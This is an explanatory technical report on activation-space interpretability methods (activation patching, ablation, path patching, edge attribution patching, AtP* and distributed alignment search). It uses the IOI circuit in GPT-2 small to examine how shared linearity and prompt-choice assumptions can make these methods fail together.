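# Shared Assumptions and Correlated Failures in Activation-Space Interpretability

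## What do activation-space methods do, and what would it mean for them to fail together?

Activation-space interpretability is a group of techniques for finding out how a neural network produces a behaviour by observing or changing the numbers the network computes while it runs. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal computations rather than only its inputs and outputs. The best-known techniques are activation patching, ablation, path patching, edge attribution patching and distributed alignment search. Researchers often back one claim with several of these techniques and treat agreement between them as added support. Agreement adds less support if the techniques tend to go wrong on the same cases.

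### Activations, weights and the residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

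At the start of a forward pass the network replaces each token by a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and many thousands in a large one. A series of layers follows. Each layer has an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and neither overwrites the vector: each computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out as a single sum, which in shortened form is

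h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 holds the vectors of the input tokens and the other terms are the outputs of the modules up to layer ℓ. The addition is exact. The terms themselves are less simple, because each depends, usually in a nonlinear way, on the stream as it stood when that module took its input. A change to an early term therefore alters later terms as well. The formula also leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the stream before each module, which Barez and colleagues treat as approximately linear for any one fixed input.

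An attention module consists of several heads working in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues show that its output is the plain sum of what the heads produce separately. Heads move information between positions in the text. The output of one head at position i is

Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j, with A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

Here x_j is the residual stream at position j, and A_ij is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine which positions the head takes information from, and the value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what it adds at position i. An MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix.

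The four W matrices in this formula are weights, which stay the same for every input once training ends. The vectors x and the attention pattern A are activations, which the model computes for each particular input. Activation-space methods draw their evidence from x, A and similar quantities. Weight-space analyses study the matrices directly, or edit them and run the model.

### The indirect object identification task

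A much-used test case comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like this one:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple procedure gives this answer by listing the names so far, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The task, abbreviated IOI, is still used, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

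The usual score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, a difference that gives the right name odds of about 35 to 1 over the other. The model ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3 per cent of the time. This ranking is a lenient test, since the model gave the correct name an average probability of only 49 per cent.

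Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference (the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's) to other metrics because it suits the additive structure of the residual stream. Suppose a model must choose between two names, and the repeated name is wrong. A component that always lowers the repeated name's logit by 1 adds 1 to the difference in every run. By contrast, raising a logit by 2 can raise the probability by one percentage point or forty, depending on the baseline. Components that raise both names' logits equally also leave the difference unchanged. But an intervention that only lowers the wrong answer's logit will look like an improvement.

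Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven groups. This is an example of a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose carries out a behaviour.

| Group | Heads | Where they act | Reported role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | the token after the first "John" | copy information about "John" one position forward |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
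| Induction | 4 | the second "John" | attend to the token after the first "John" and supply the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | the last token | attend to the second "John" and steer the Name Movers away from that name |
| Name Mover | 3 | the last token | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | the last token | attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
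| Backup Name Mover | 8 | the last token | move the name when the regular Name Movers are out of action |

The counts include three heads whose attention patterns are blurred, which makes their roles less certain. The MLPs are not included because Wang and colleagues did not study them closely, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. Researchers still speak of "the IOI circuit", which may wrongly suggest that there is only one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a simpler copying task in other models, repeated searches returned circuits with different connections that did the same job.

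### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on another input. It needs a pair of prompts that differ in the property being studied. For IOI, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) makes the pair by changing the second "John" to "Mary". The corrupted prompt then ends "Mary gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "John".

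1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the head's output.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, still computed as "Mary" minus "John". It will now normally be negative.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, overwrite the head's output with the saved clean one, and let all later layers recompute.

The effect of the patch is the fraction of the gap that it closes:

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

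In a hypothetical example, the clean run gives +3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run 0. The patch closes half the gap, so it scores 0.5.

Inserting clean values into a corrupted run is called denoising. It tests sufficiency, meaning whether restoring the activation brings the behaviour back. In noising, the researcher instead runs the clean prompt, inserts the head's output from the corrupted prompt, and checks whether the behaviour breaks. This tests necessity.

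Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric. If a component C needs correct signals from both A and B to give the right answer, restoring only one of them in a corrupted run leaves the other wrong, so denoising one component at a time misses both, while noising identifies each. If either signal is enough, corrupting one leaves the other to supply the correct signal, so noising one component at a time misses both, while denoising identifies each. Restoring an activation can also be "sufficient" to recover the right answer even though much of the computation happened elsewhere, because a late-layer activation from the clean run already carries the results of earlier layers' computation on the clean prompt.

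The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much as the direction. Patching detects activations that deal with the difference between the two prompts, but not those that deal only with what the prompts share. If the corruption replaces "John" and "Mary" with other names but keeps the sentence pattern, patching finds where the model represents the names themselves. It will not find a component that detects that *some* name occurs twice, since a name occurs twice in both prompts.

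Zhang and Nanda patched the IOI heads one at a time in the denoising direction. Using logit difference as the metric, they detected three of the four S-Inhibition heads but only one of the three Name Movers. They concluded that recovering the full circuit requires path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of swapping in a matched alternative. The three usual forms of ablation differ in what they put in its place for the rest of the run.

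Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and suggested that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant background, which zeroing removes along with the information. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of inputs, which keeps the constant part and removes only what varies. The choice of inputs therefore matters. In every IOI prompt one name occurs twice, so an average over IOI prompts would preserve the signal that the ablation should remove. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, using one template at a time to keep the grammar fixed. Resample ablation inserts the component's value from another input, often a random one. This is mechanically the same operation as noising, and Heimersheim and Nanda list the two together.

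Researchers also use ablation to judge a whole circuit. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside their 26 and compared the result with the intact model. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance. This is its faithfulness score. The circuit did less well on a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, most of the intact model's 3.56.

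### Path patching, and two methods that search

When a researcher patches a head, every later component that depends on it changes as well. The effect on the output mixes the head's direct influence with influence that passes through other heads. Path patching separates the two by letting the change travel only from a chosen sender to a chosen receiver. In the version of Wang and colleagues the new input is a sentence with three random names, and the method takes four forward passes:

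1. Run the original prompt and save all activations.
2. Do the same for the new prompt.
3. Run the original prompt with every attention head frozen at its original value, except the sender, which takes its value from the new prompt. MLPs and layer normalisation recompute. Record what would now arrive at the receiver.
4. Run the original prompt once more, insert only the recorded value at the receiver, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

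When the receiver is the final residual stream, the method measures direct effects on the output. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the Name Movers, sharply lowered the logit difference (the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero). Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10, the Negative Name Movers, raised it. Wang and colleagues then used the Name Movers' queries as the receiver and found the S-Inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. They continued backwards through the model, using what they found at each step to choose the next receiver.

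Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their device is to write the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. A network with two layers f_0 and f_1 computes

G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x

and has four paths from input to output, which become visible once the copies carry separate labels:

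f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0

To test whether f_1 uses the output of f_0, the researcher changes x_3 to another input and leaves the other copies alone. If the output barely changes, on average over a dataset, that path does not matter for that dataset. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make this restriction explicit by treating the dataset as part of the definition of the behaviour. The test can also refute a favoured explanation. When they tested the simplest account of induction heads in a two-layer model, the paths in that account explained only 28.2 per cent of the effect.

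Patching connections one by one is slow, because even GPT-2 small has on the order of ten thousand of them. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, for all connections at once. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports that this takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to search for a linear subspace of the activations that, when patched, behaves like a variable in an algorithm the researcher has proposed.

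### Correlated failure

Consider the claim that head 9.9 copies the correct name to the output, and let two methods each return a verdict on it. Any two methods of reasonable quality will agree often, simply because both respond to the truth, so frequent agreement does not betray a common flaw. The independence that matters is conditional. Given whether the claim is true, the verdict of one method should tell nothing further about the verdict of the other. With H for the claim and A and B for the two verdicts,

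P(A | H, B) = P(A | H)

and the same must hold when H is false. Two methods show correlated failure when they are wrong on the same cases more often than this condition allows. Take 100 false claims, of which each method wrongly endorses 20. If the errors are independent, the methods will jointly endorse about 4. If one mistaken assumption lies behind both sets of errors, the overlap may come close to 20, and the second method then adds almost nothing to the first.

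An error of this kind is systematic, because zero ablation of the same head on the same prompts gives the same misleading answer every time. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, shows that the case for varied evidence changes when unreliable sources are treated as systematically biased instead of random. He also allows independence to come in degrees, which fits the interpretability case. Noising and denoising fail on different arrangements of components, as the example of A, B and C showed, so their errors are partly independent even though both are forms of activation patching. But if both use the same pair of prompts, they will miss the same things wherever the two prompts are alike.

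Epidemiologists distinguish replication from triangulation. Replication tests the same hypothesis again in much the same way on new data, which guards against chance. Mean-ablating the Name Movers on a fresh batch of IOI prompts would be replication. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines triangulation as combining approaches whose main sources of potential bias are unrelated. Triangulation is strongest when those biases would push the results in opposite directions, because agreement is then hard to attribute to bias. Using several methods with different names may therefore be triangulation or something closer to replication, depending on the methods' assumptions.

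*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) illustrates the risk by stress-testing claims about what attention heads do. It applied standard tests within single prompts: whether the head was necessary, whether the relevant information was readable from its output, and whether patching repaired the behaviour. Passing these tests did not imply that the head's computation would transfer cleanly to another prompt. The valid results cover only the heads tested in Qwen-family models, but a researcher studying those heads could have seen all three tests seem to confirm a general role and still been wrong about it.

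This report examines the two-part thesis that activation-space methods share assumptions of this sort. According to the first part, which concerns linearity, the methods assume that the contributions of components add up, that a gradient at one point predicts the effect of a large change, or that the variables a model uses lie along straight directions in its activations. These are different assumptions, and a method may need one without the others. The second part concerns the methods' reliance on forward passes. Every activation comes from a run on some input, so the evidence covers only the inputs and interventions that someone chose.

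Either part could hold without the other. Replacing a head's whole output with its value from another prompt requires no linear approximation, but the result covers only the prompts sampled. Multiplying the matrices of two heads to see how strongly one can feed the other requires no prompts, but it treats everything between them as linear. A method can also combine evidence from weights and activations. To check that the Name Movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream after the first MLP, multiplied it by each Name Mover's value and output matrices, and converted the result to logits. The input name was among the top five tokens in over 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They said that fully validating the Duplicate Token and Induction heads would require further checks on the parameters, which they did not have time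 to do.

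## In what sense do patching, ablation and edge attribution assume linearity?

The claim that these methods assume linearity can mean three things. Local linearity means that the slope at one point predicts the effect of a large change. Additivity means that the effect of changing two components together equals the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. Linear representation means that a concept the model uses corresponds to a direction, or a flat subspace, in activation space.

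The residual stream guarantees none of these, because later heads and MLPs respond nonlinearly to its sum.

| Method | How it gets its number | Local linearity | Additivity | Linear representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | swaps in a saved activation and reruns the later layers | not needed | needed to rank or sum single scores | not needed when swapping a whole output |
| Ablation | swaps in zero, an average or a random value and reruns | not needed | needed to rank or sum single scores, but not to remove a group at once | not needed |
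| Path patching | swaps the signal on one path and reruns | not needed | needed to rank or sum single paths | not needed |
| Attribution patching and EAP | multiplies the change in activation by a gradient | needed | needed to build a circuit from the scores | not needed |
| DAS | trains a subspace, swaps the activation inside it and reruns | not needed | not needed for a single variable | needed |

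### Exact interventions and the AND gate

Activation patching, ablation and path patching rerun the network with its nonlinear functions in place, so they measure the true effect of a given intervention on a given prompt. Researchers assume linearity when they use the scores of single components to judge which matter most or to estimate the combined effect of a group.

Suppose a circuit outputs L = m₁·m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are signals from two heads. On the clean prompt both signals are 1, so L = 1. On the corrupted prompt both are 0, so L = 0, and the total effect to explain is 1.

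- Denoising: restoring m₁ alone gives 1·0 = 0, and restoring m₂ alone gives 0·1 = 0. The two effects sum to 0.
- Noising: corrupting m₁ alone gives 0·1 = 0, a loss of 1, and corrupting m₂ alone also loses 1. The two losses sum to 2.

All four measurements are correct, but neither sum equals the total effect. Scores can still rank components without adding up exactly, but only if each component's individual score indicates how much it matters in combination with others. Denoising fails this condition here because it scores both halves of the gate as irrelevant.

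Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the discrepancy a formula. For any one component, call everything that reaches later layers without passing through it the bypass. Every component in a transformer has a bypass, because the residual stream carries earlier information around it. Four runs are then possible, with the component and the bypass each taking clean or corrupted values, and the interaction is

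INT = Y(clean) − Y(denoised) − Y(noised) + Y(corrupted)

where Y is the score of each run. The noising effect always equals the denoising effect plus INT. For m₁ in the gate, INT = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which is the whole of its noising effect. In the vocabulary of causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that asks how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, denoising measures the "pure indirect effect" and noising the "natural indirect effect".

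Vaidvanathan and colleagues also prove what controls the size of the interaction. If δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts and δ_B is the change in the bypass, then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) of the score with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. It measures how curved the rest of the network is. The interaction is zero if changing the prompt leaves either the component or the bypass unchanged. It is also zero if the later layers respond to each independently of the other, as they do when they compute a linear function plus a constant. If the prompts differ only slightly, both δ terms are small, so the interaction is too.

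Some benchmarks make the problem look rarer than it is. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, so that researchers can test circuit-finding methods against a known answer. It gives each program variable a separate part of the residual stream. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that every interaction was below 0.00001 in 99 of 129 such programs, so doing well on these models hardly shows that a method can handle interactions.

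### What interaction did to the IOI results

In trained models, how much noising and denoising disagree depends heavily on the prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used exact patching to rank all the attention heads, once by noising and once by denoising, and compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15.

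This limits Heimersheim and Nanda's rule of thumb that most patching effects are linear and additive in logit space. The rule holds for a head's direct effect on the output, apart from layer normalisation, but they acknowledge that it fails where a component's output depends on other components. The correlations suggest that the rule describes narrow prompt pairs reasonably well and wide pairs poorly.

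The values below show which IOI heads gain and which lose. They are means over 1,000 prompt pairs with unrelated names, in units of logit difference, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | +2.58 (1) | −2.28 | +0.29 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | +1.09 (2) | −1.56 | −0.47 (142) |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.02 (133) | +1.24 | +1.21 (1) |
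| 5.5 | Induction | +0.02 (19) | +1.06 | +1.08 (2) |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | +0.00 (62) | +0.45 | +0.45 (7) |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.61 (144) | +0.37 | −1.25 (144) |

Heads 5.5 and 4.11 behave like one input of the AND gate. Their signal about the repeated name is useful only if the heads that act on it also receive the other inputs they need, so restoring one of them in a run with three unrelated names does almost nothing. The Name Movers show the opposite pattern: they matter less when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt. Redundancy among heads can produce this kind of negative interaction, but the interaction alone does not prove redundancy.

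A researcher who kept the top 26 heads by denoising would lose eight of the nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads, while noising would keep all nine but rank Name Mover 9.6 third from the bottom. Choosing closer prompts does not solve this. When the two names are swapped, interaction shrinks and the rankings nearly agree, but noising then leaves all four Induction heads outside the top 26. Noising and denoising can therefore agree closely because the prompt pair causes both to miss the same components. The averages also hide wide variation across prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than the mean.

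The same failure appears with whole groups of heads. Replacing the activations of the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and replacing those of the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. If these effects were additive, replacing all 144 together would have lowered it by 6.19, but the measured drop was 3.68. The heads outside the circuit favoured the correct name when the circuit was intact, but pushed the model towards the wrong name by 1.08 once the circuit's activations had been replaced.

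The sum of separate ablation effects can also underestimate their joint effect. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the task score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 that additivity predicts.

### Attribution patching as a first-order estimate

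Exact patching needs a separate run for each component. In *AtP∗*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Attribution patching replaces these runs with one gradient-based approximation.

Let a be the activation in the run under study, a′ the value to insert, and L the score as a function of that activation. The true effect of the patch is L(a′) − L(a). A Taylor series writes it in powers of the change:

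L(a′) − L(a) = (a′ − a)ᵀ ∇L(a) + ½ (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a) + …

Here ∇L(a) is the gradient, the list of slopes of L with respect to each number in the activation, and H is the Hessian at a. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Two forward passes give a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass, which training also uses to compute gradients, gives every ∇L(a).

EAP applies the same idea to the connection between an earlier component u and a later component v. The input of v is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so patching only this connection changes v's input by z′_u − z_u, the difference in u's output between the two prompts. The score is

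(z′_u − z_u)ᵀ ∇_v L

where ∇_v L is the gradient with respect to v's input. This step uses the additive structure of the residual stream, which is exact. The approximation lies in assuming that L goes on changing at the same rate over the whole distance. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, then sort the edges by absolute score and keep the top k as the circuit, and there additivity comes in as well.

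A simple function can satisfy one of the two assumptions and violate the other. With m₂ held fixed, the AND gate is linear in m₁, so attribution patching gives exactly the same scores as exact patching: 1 for each input at the clean point and 0 for each at the corrupted point. Checking the scores by exact patching would therefore not reveal that their sums differ from the effect of patching both inputs together.

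A threshold has the opposite effect. Let L = max(0, a − 1), with a = 0 on the corrupted prompt and a = 3 on the clean one. There is only one component, so there are no interactions, and exact patching correctly gives L(3) − L(0) = 2. But the slope at a = 0 is zero, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 3 × 0 = 0. Using the slope at the clean point also gives the wrong answer. That slope is 1, so the estimated drop in L is 3 instead of 2.

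The choice of score can cause the same failure everywhere. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the patched model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. Before any patch it is zero, its lowest possible value, so every slope is also zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using task-specific scores, such as the logit difference.

### Averaging gradients along the path

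*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addresses flat gradients by averaging the slope at several points between the two inputs. The method is called EAP-IG, after integrated gradients, an older technique for scoring input words. In the threshold example, the slope is 0 over the first third of the path from 0 to 3 and 1 over the rest. The average slope is ⅔, which gives the true effect of 3 × ⅔ = 2. With the five steps the paper uses, the points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. Four of the five slopes are 1, so the average is 0.8 and the estimate is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.

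This recovery depends on moving the activation itself along a straight line. EAP-IG instead blends the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, and lets all the components change together. The number of passes through the model then does not grow with its depth, but the score no longer estimates the effect of patching one edge with the rest held fixed. On the AND gate, if both signals rise together from 0 to 1, the average slope for each is ½, so each gets a score of ½. These scores sum to the total effect, but match neither the denoising effects (0 and 0) nor the noising effects (1 and 1).

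Perhaps for this reason, Hanna and colleagues got mixed results on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with exact patching effects than EAP's did, but were not consistently closer to them. Even so, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task, and often much more faithful. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits reproduced none of the model's behaviour until they included 1,000 of the 32,491 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP too low. On naming a country from its capital, EAP-IG's circuits scored at least 0.2 higher than EAP's at every size, on a scale where 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model.

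Hanna and colleagues also built circuits from exact patching scores. On IOI, these circuits quickly passed 0.8 faithfulness, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 when using the logit difference. But on hypernymy, where the model must complete "diamonds, and other" with a word like "gems", EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness by 2,000 edges and the circuits from exact scores did not. Exact scores have no gradient error, so the shortfall must come from assembling a circuit out of separately measured edges. Hanna and colleagues caution, however, that the EAP-IG circuits may have scored well by leaving out heads that work against the right answer.

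### What AtP∗ repairs

Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that attribution patching scores near zero, and traced many of these errors to two causes, one of which is saturated attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens whose scores before the softmax are 8 and 0. The first token gets 99.97 per cent of the attention. If a patch lowers the 8 to 0, that share falls to 50 per cent, but the gradient predicts a fall of only about 0.3 percentage points, because the softmax is nearly flat at the starting point. To correct this, AtP∗ recomputes the softmax exactly for each patched query or key, and uses the gradient only for the computation after it.

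The other cause is cancellation. A component may affect the output directly and, in the opposite direction, through later layers. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is +1. A 10 per cent error that turns −9 into −9.9 shrinks the estimate to 0.1. AtP∗ repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results, so that cancellation in one estimate does not hide the component.

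Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that recomputing the softmax produced most of the improvement for attention components. Blocking gradients helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt pair.

Both repairs concern local linearity, and AtP∗ still treats the rest of the network as linear. Kramár and colleagues recommend using it to shortlist components and then patching the highest-scoring ones exactly. This identifies components whose effects the gradient overestimated, but not those it underestimated and left off the list. To check for missed components, they patch random subsets of the remaining ones and compute a statistical upper bound on how large an overlooked effect could be. This test attributes a subset's effect to its members and is unbiased only if they do not interact,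 so the safeguard against failures of local linearity relies on additivity.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, go back to the Taylor series and restore the next term. Writing δ for the change in activation, their corrected estimate is

δᵀ ∇L + ½ δᵀ H δ

The Hessian of a large activation has too many entries to write out, but its product with δ takes only one further backward pass. From the same quantities they form a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first:

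R = |δᵀ H δ| / (2 |δᵀ ∇L|)

The dropped curvature is small relative to the estimate when the value is far below 1, but could double the estimate or cancel it when the value is near 1. On Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 40 per cent of the heads and neurons tested. It caught 89 per cent of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flags were correct. The measure is useful as a warning, and a low score is more informative than a high one.

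Zhang and Wang propose computing the score for every component and correcting only those it flags. They report 97 per cent of the benefit for 28 per cent of the computation, but the second figure does not seem to include computing the scores. The numerator of R is the correction itself apart from the factor of ½, so computing the score also gives the one-step correction. Selecting components can therefore save computation only in the multi-step version, which divides the patch into several smaller steps and applies the correction at each.

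The multi-step version is often necessary. In the threshold example, the slope and curvature are both zero at a = 0, so a one-step correction still gives 0, while five steps give 1.8. (The sharp corner violates the smoothness condition in Zhang and Wang's proofs, but a rounded threshold that starts far enough away behaves similarly.) The table gives the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

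| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

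On IOI, the five-step correction removes most of the error in three of these four models. In Pythia-410M, the patch is so large that a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. On factual recall, the corrections barely help, and errors of 32 to 64 per cent remain in all five models tested. Zhang and Wang corrupted those prompts by putting a random token in third position, which may move the activations too far for a short series of local corrections. In the text, they also report that the one-step correction reduces error for attention heads by 72 to 90 per cent, but only one of the fourteen model–task pairs in their main comparison improves by that much.

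Integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time, performed about as well as the five-step correction on most of the smaller models. Zhang and Wang estimate that this use of integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task in models of 8 billion parameters or more, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for the one-step correction.

Zhang and Wang also argue that fixes such as AtP∗ are incomplete because they address the nonlinearity next to the patched component, while most of the error arises further downstream. For MLP neurons, they found that the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, with almost no correlation between the two. This is good evidence against correcting by local curvature, but weaker evidence against AtP∗, which recomputes the softmax exactly and which they left out of their comparison because it works on different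 units.

Errors in attribution patching can change which heads a circuit includes. Zhang and Wang found that head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, the Previous Token head in the earlier table, ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction raised it to 12th. A circuit made of the 26 heads with the highest uncorrected scores would have left it out.

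### Which assumptions the methods share

Attribution patching, EAP and their refinements assume local linearity. Activation patching, ablation and path patching do not, so they can check a gradient score independently of that assumption. Checking the components that score high takes little compute, but the important components that the gradient score misses are among the thousands that score low, and checking all of those takes much more.

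Many more methods assume additivity. Any procedure that scores components one at a time and then assembles a circuit depends on it, even if each score is exact. The second-order correction does not account for non-additive effects, because it uses only the curvature along a component's own change. In the AND gate, that curvature is zero and the non-additivity comes entirely from the mixed term between m₁ and m₂. Agreement between EAP and exact patching of single edges is therefore evidence that the gradient approximation is accurate, but not that the effects add.

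Exact patching can still test additivity if researchers patch components together. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so testing all 10,296 pairs of heads is feasible, but its 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs, and larger groups are far more numerous. In practice, researchers have to choose which groups to test, as Wang and colleagues did when they knocked out the Name Movers together. Patching each component in both directions takes fewer runs. The gap between a component's noising and denoising effects is its interaction with everything else for that pair of prompts, although the gap does not show which other components are involved.

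A separate assumption is that the model represents features linearly, as directions in activation space. Of the methods in the first table, only DAS needs this assumption. Patching a head's whole output, for example, doesn't depend on any directions inside it. The assumption is harder to check with exact patching, because a swap inside a subspace may change the output even when the model does not normally use that subspace.

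## Does a search for a linear subspace find a variable the model uses?

An activation can carry several pieces of information, and swapping the whole vector changes all of them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is meant to isolate one, such as the order of the two names in an IOI sentence, by training a subspace until patching it changes the output in the desired way. Success is only limited evidence that the model uses a variable in that subspace, because the training selects only for an effect on the output.

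### From an algorithm to a rotation

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a high-level causal model, which consists of a few variables and a rule for computing each from the ones before it. For IOI, the causal model could have one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and an output rule that returns the other name. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if setting a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as setting the corresponding part of the network.

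The test uses two inputs, a base and a source. In the algorithm, the researcher sets the variable to its value on the source and works out the resulting answer on the base. In the network, the researcher patches the corresponding activation from the source run into the base run. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention, another name for activation patching.

A small example of theirs shows why the corresponding part need not be a neuron. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, from two hidden units,

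h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. Suppose that h₁ stands for the first input, and take the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). In the algorithm, changing the first input to 1 makes the answer true. In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the answer stays false. The reason is that the hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes the two. Rotating back gives coordinates equal to x₁ and x₂. If the researcher patches the coordinate for x₁ and then undoes the rotation, the hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28, their sum is 1.88, and the answer is true.

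DAS learns such a rotation by gradient descent:

1. Choose a location in the network and the number of dimensions, k, to allot to the variable.
2. Run the base and the source, and multiply both activations by the same rotation matrix R.
3. Overwrite k of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, rotate back, and let the later layers recompute.
4. Compare the output with the answer the algorithm gives for this intervention, and adjust R to reduce the difference. The network's own weights stay fixed.

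When k is 1, the subspace is a single direction, given by a vector v of length 1, and the patched activation is

h′ = h_base + (vᵀh_source − vᵀh_base) v

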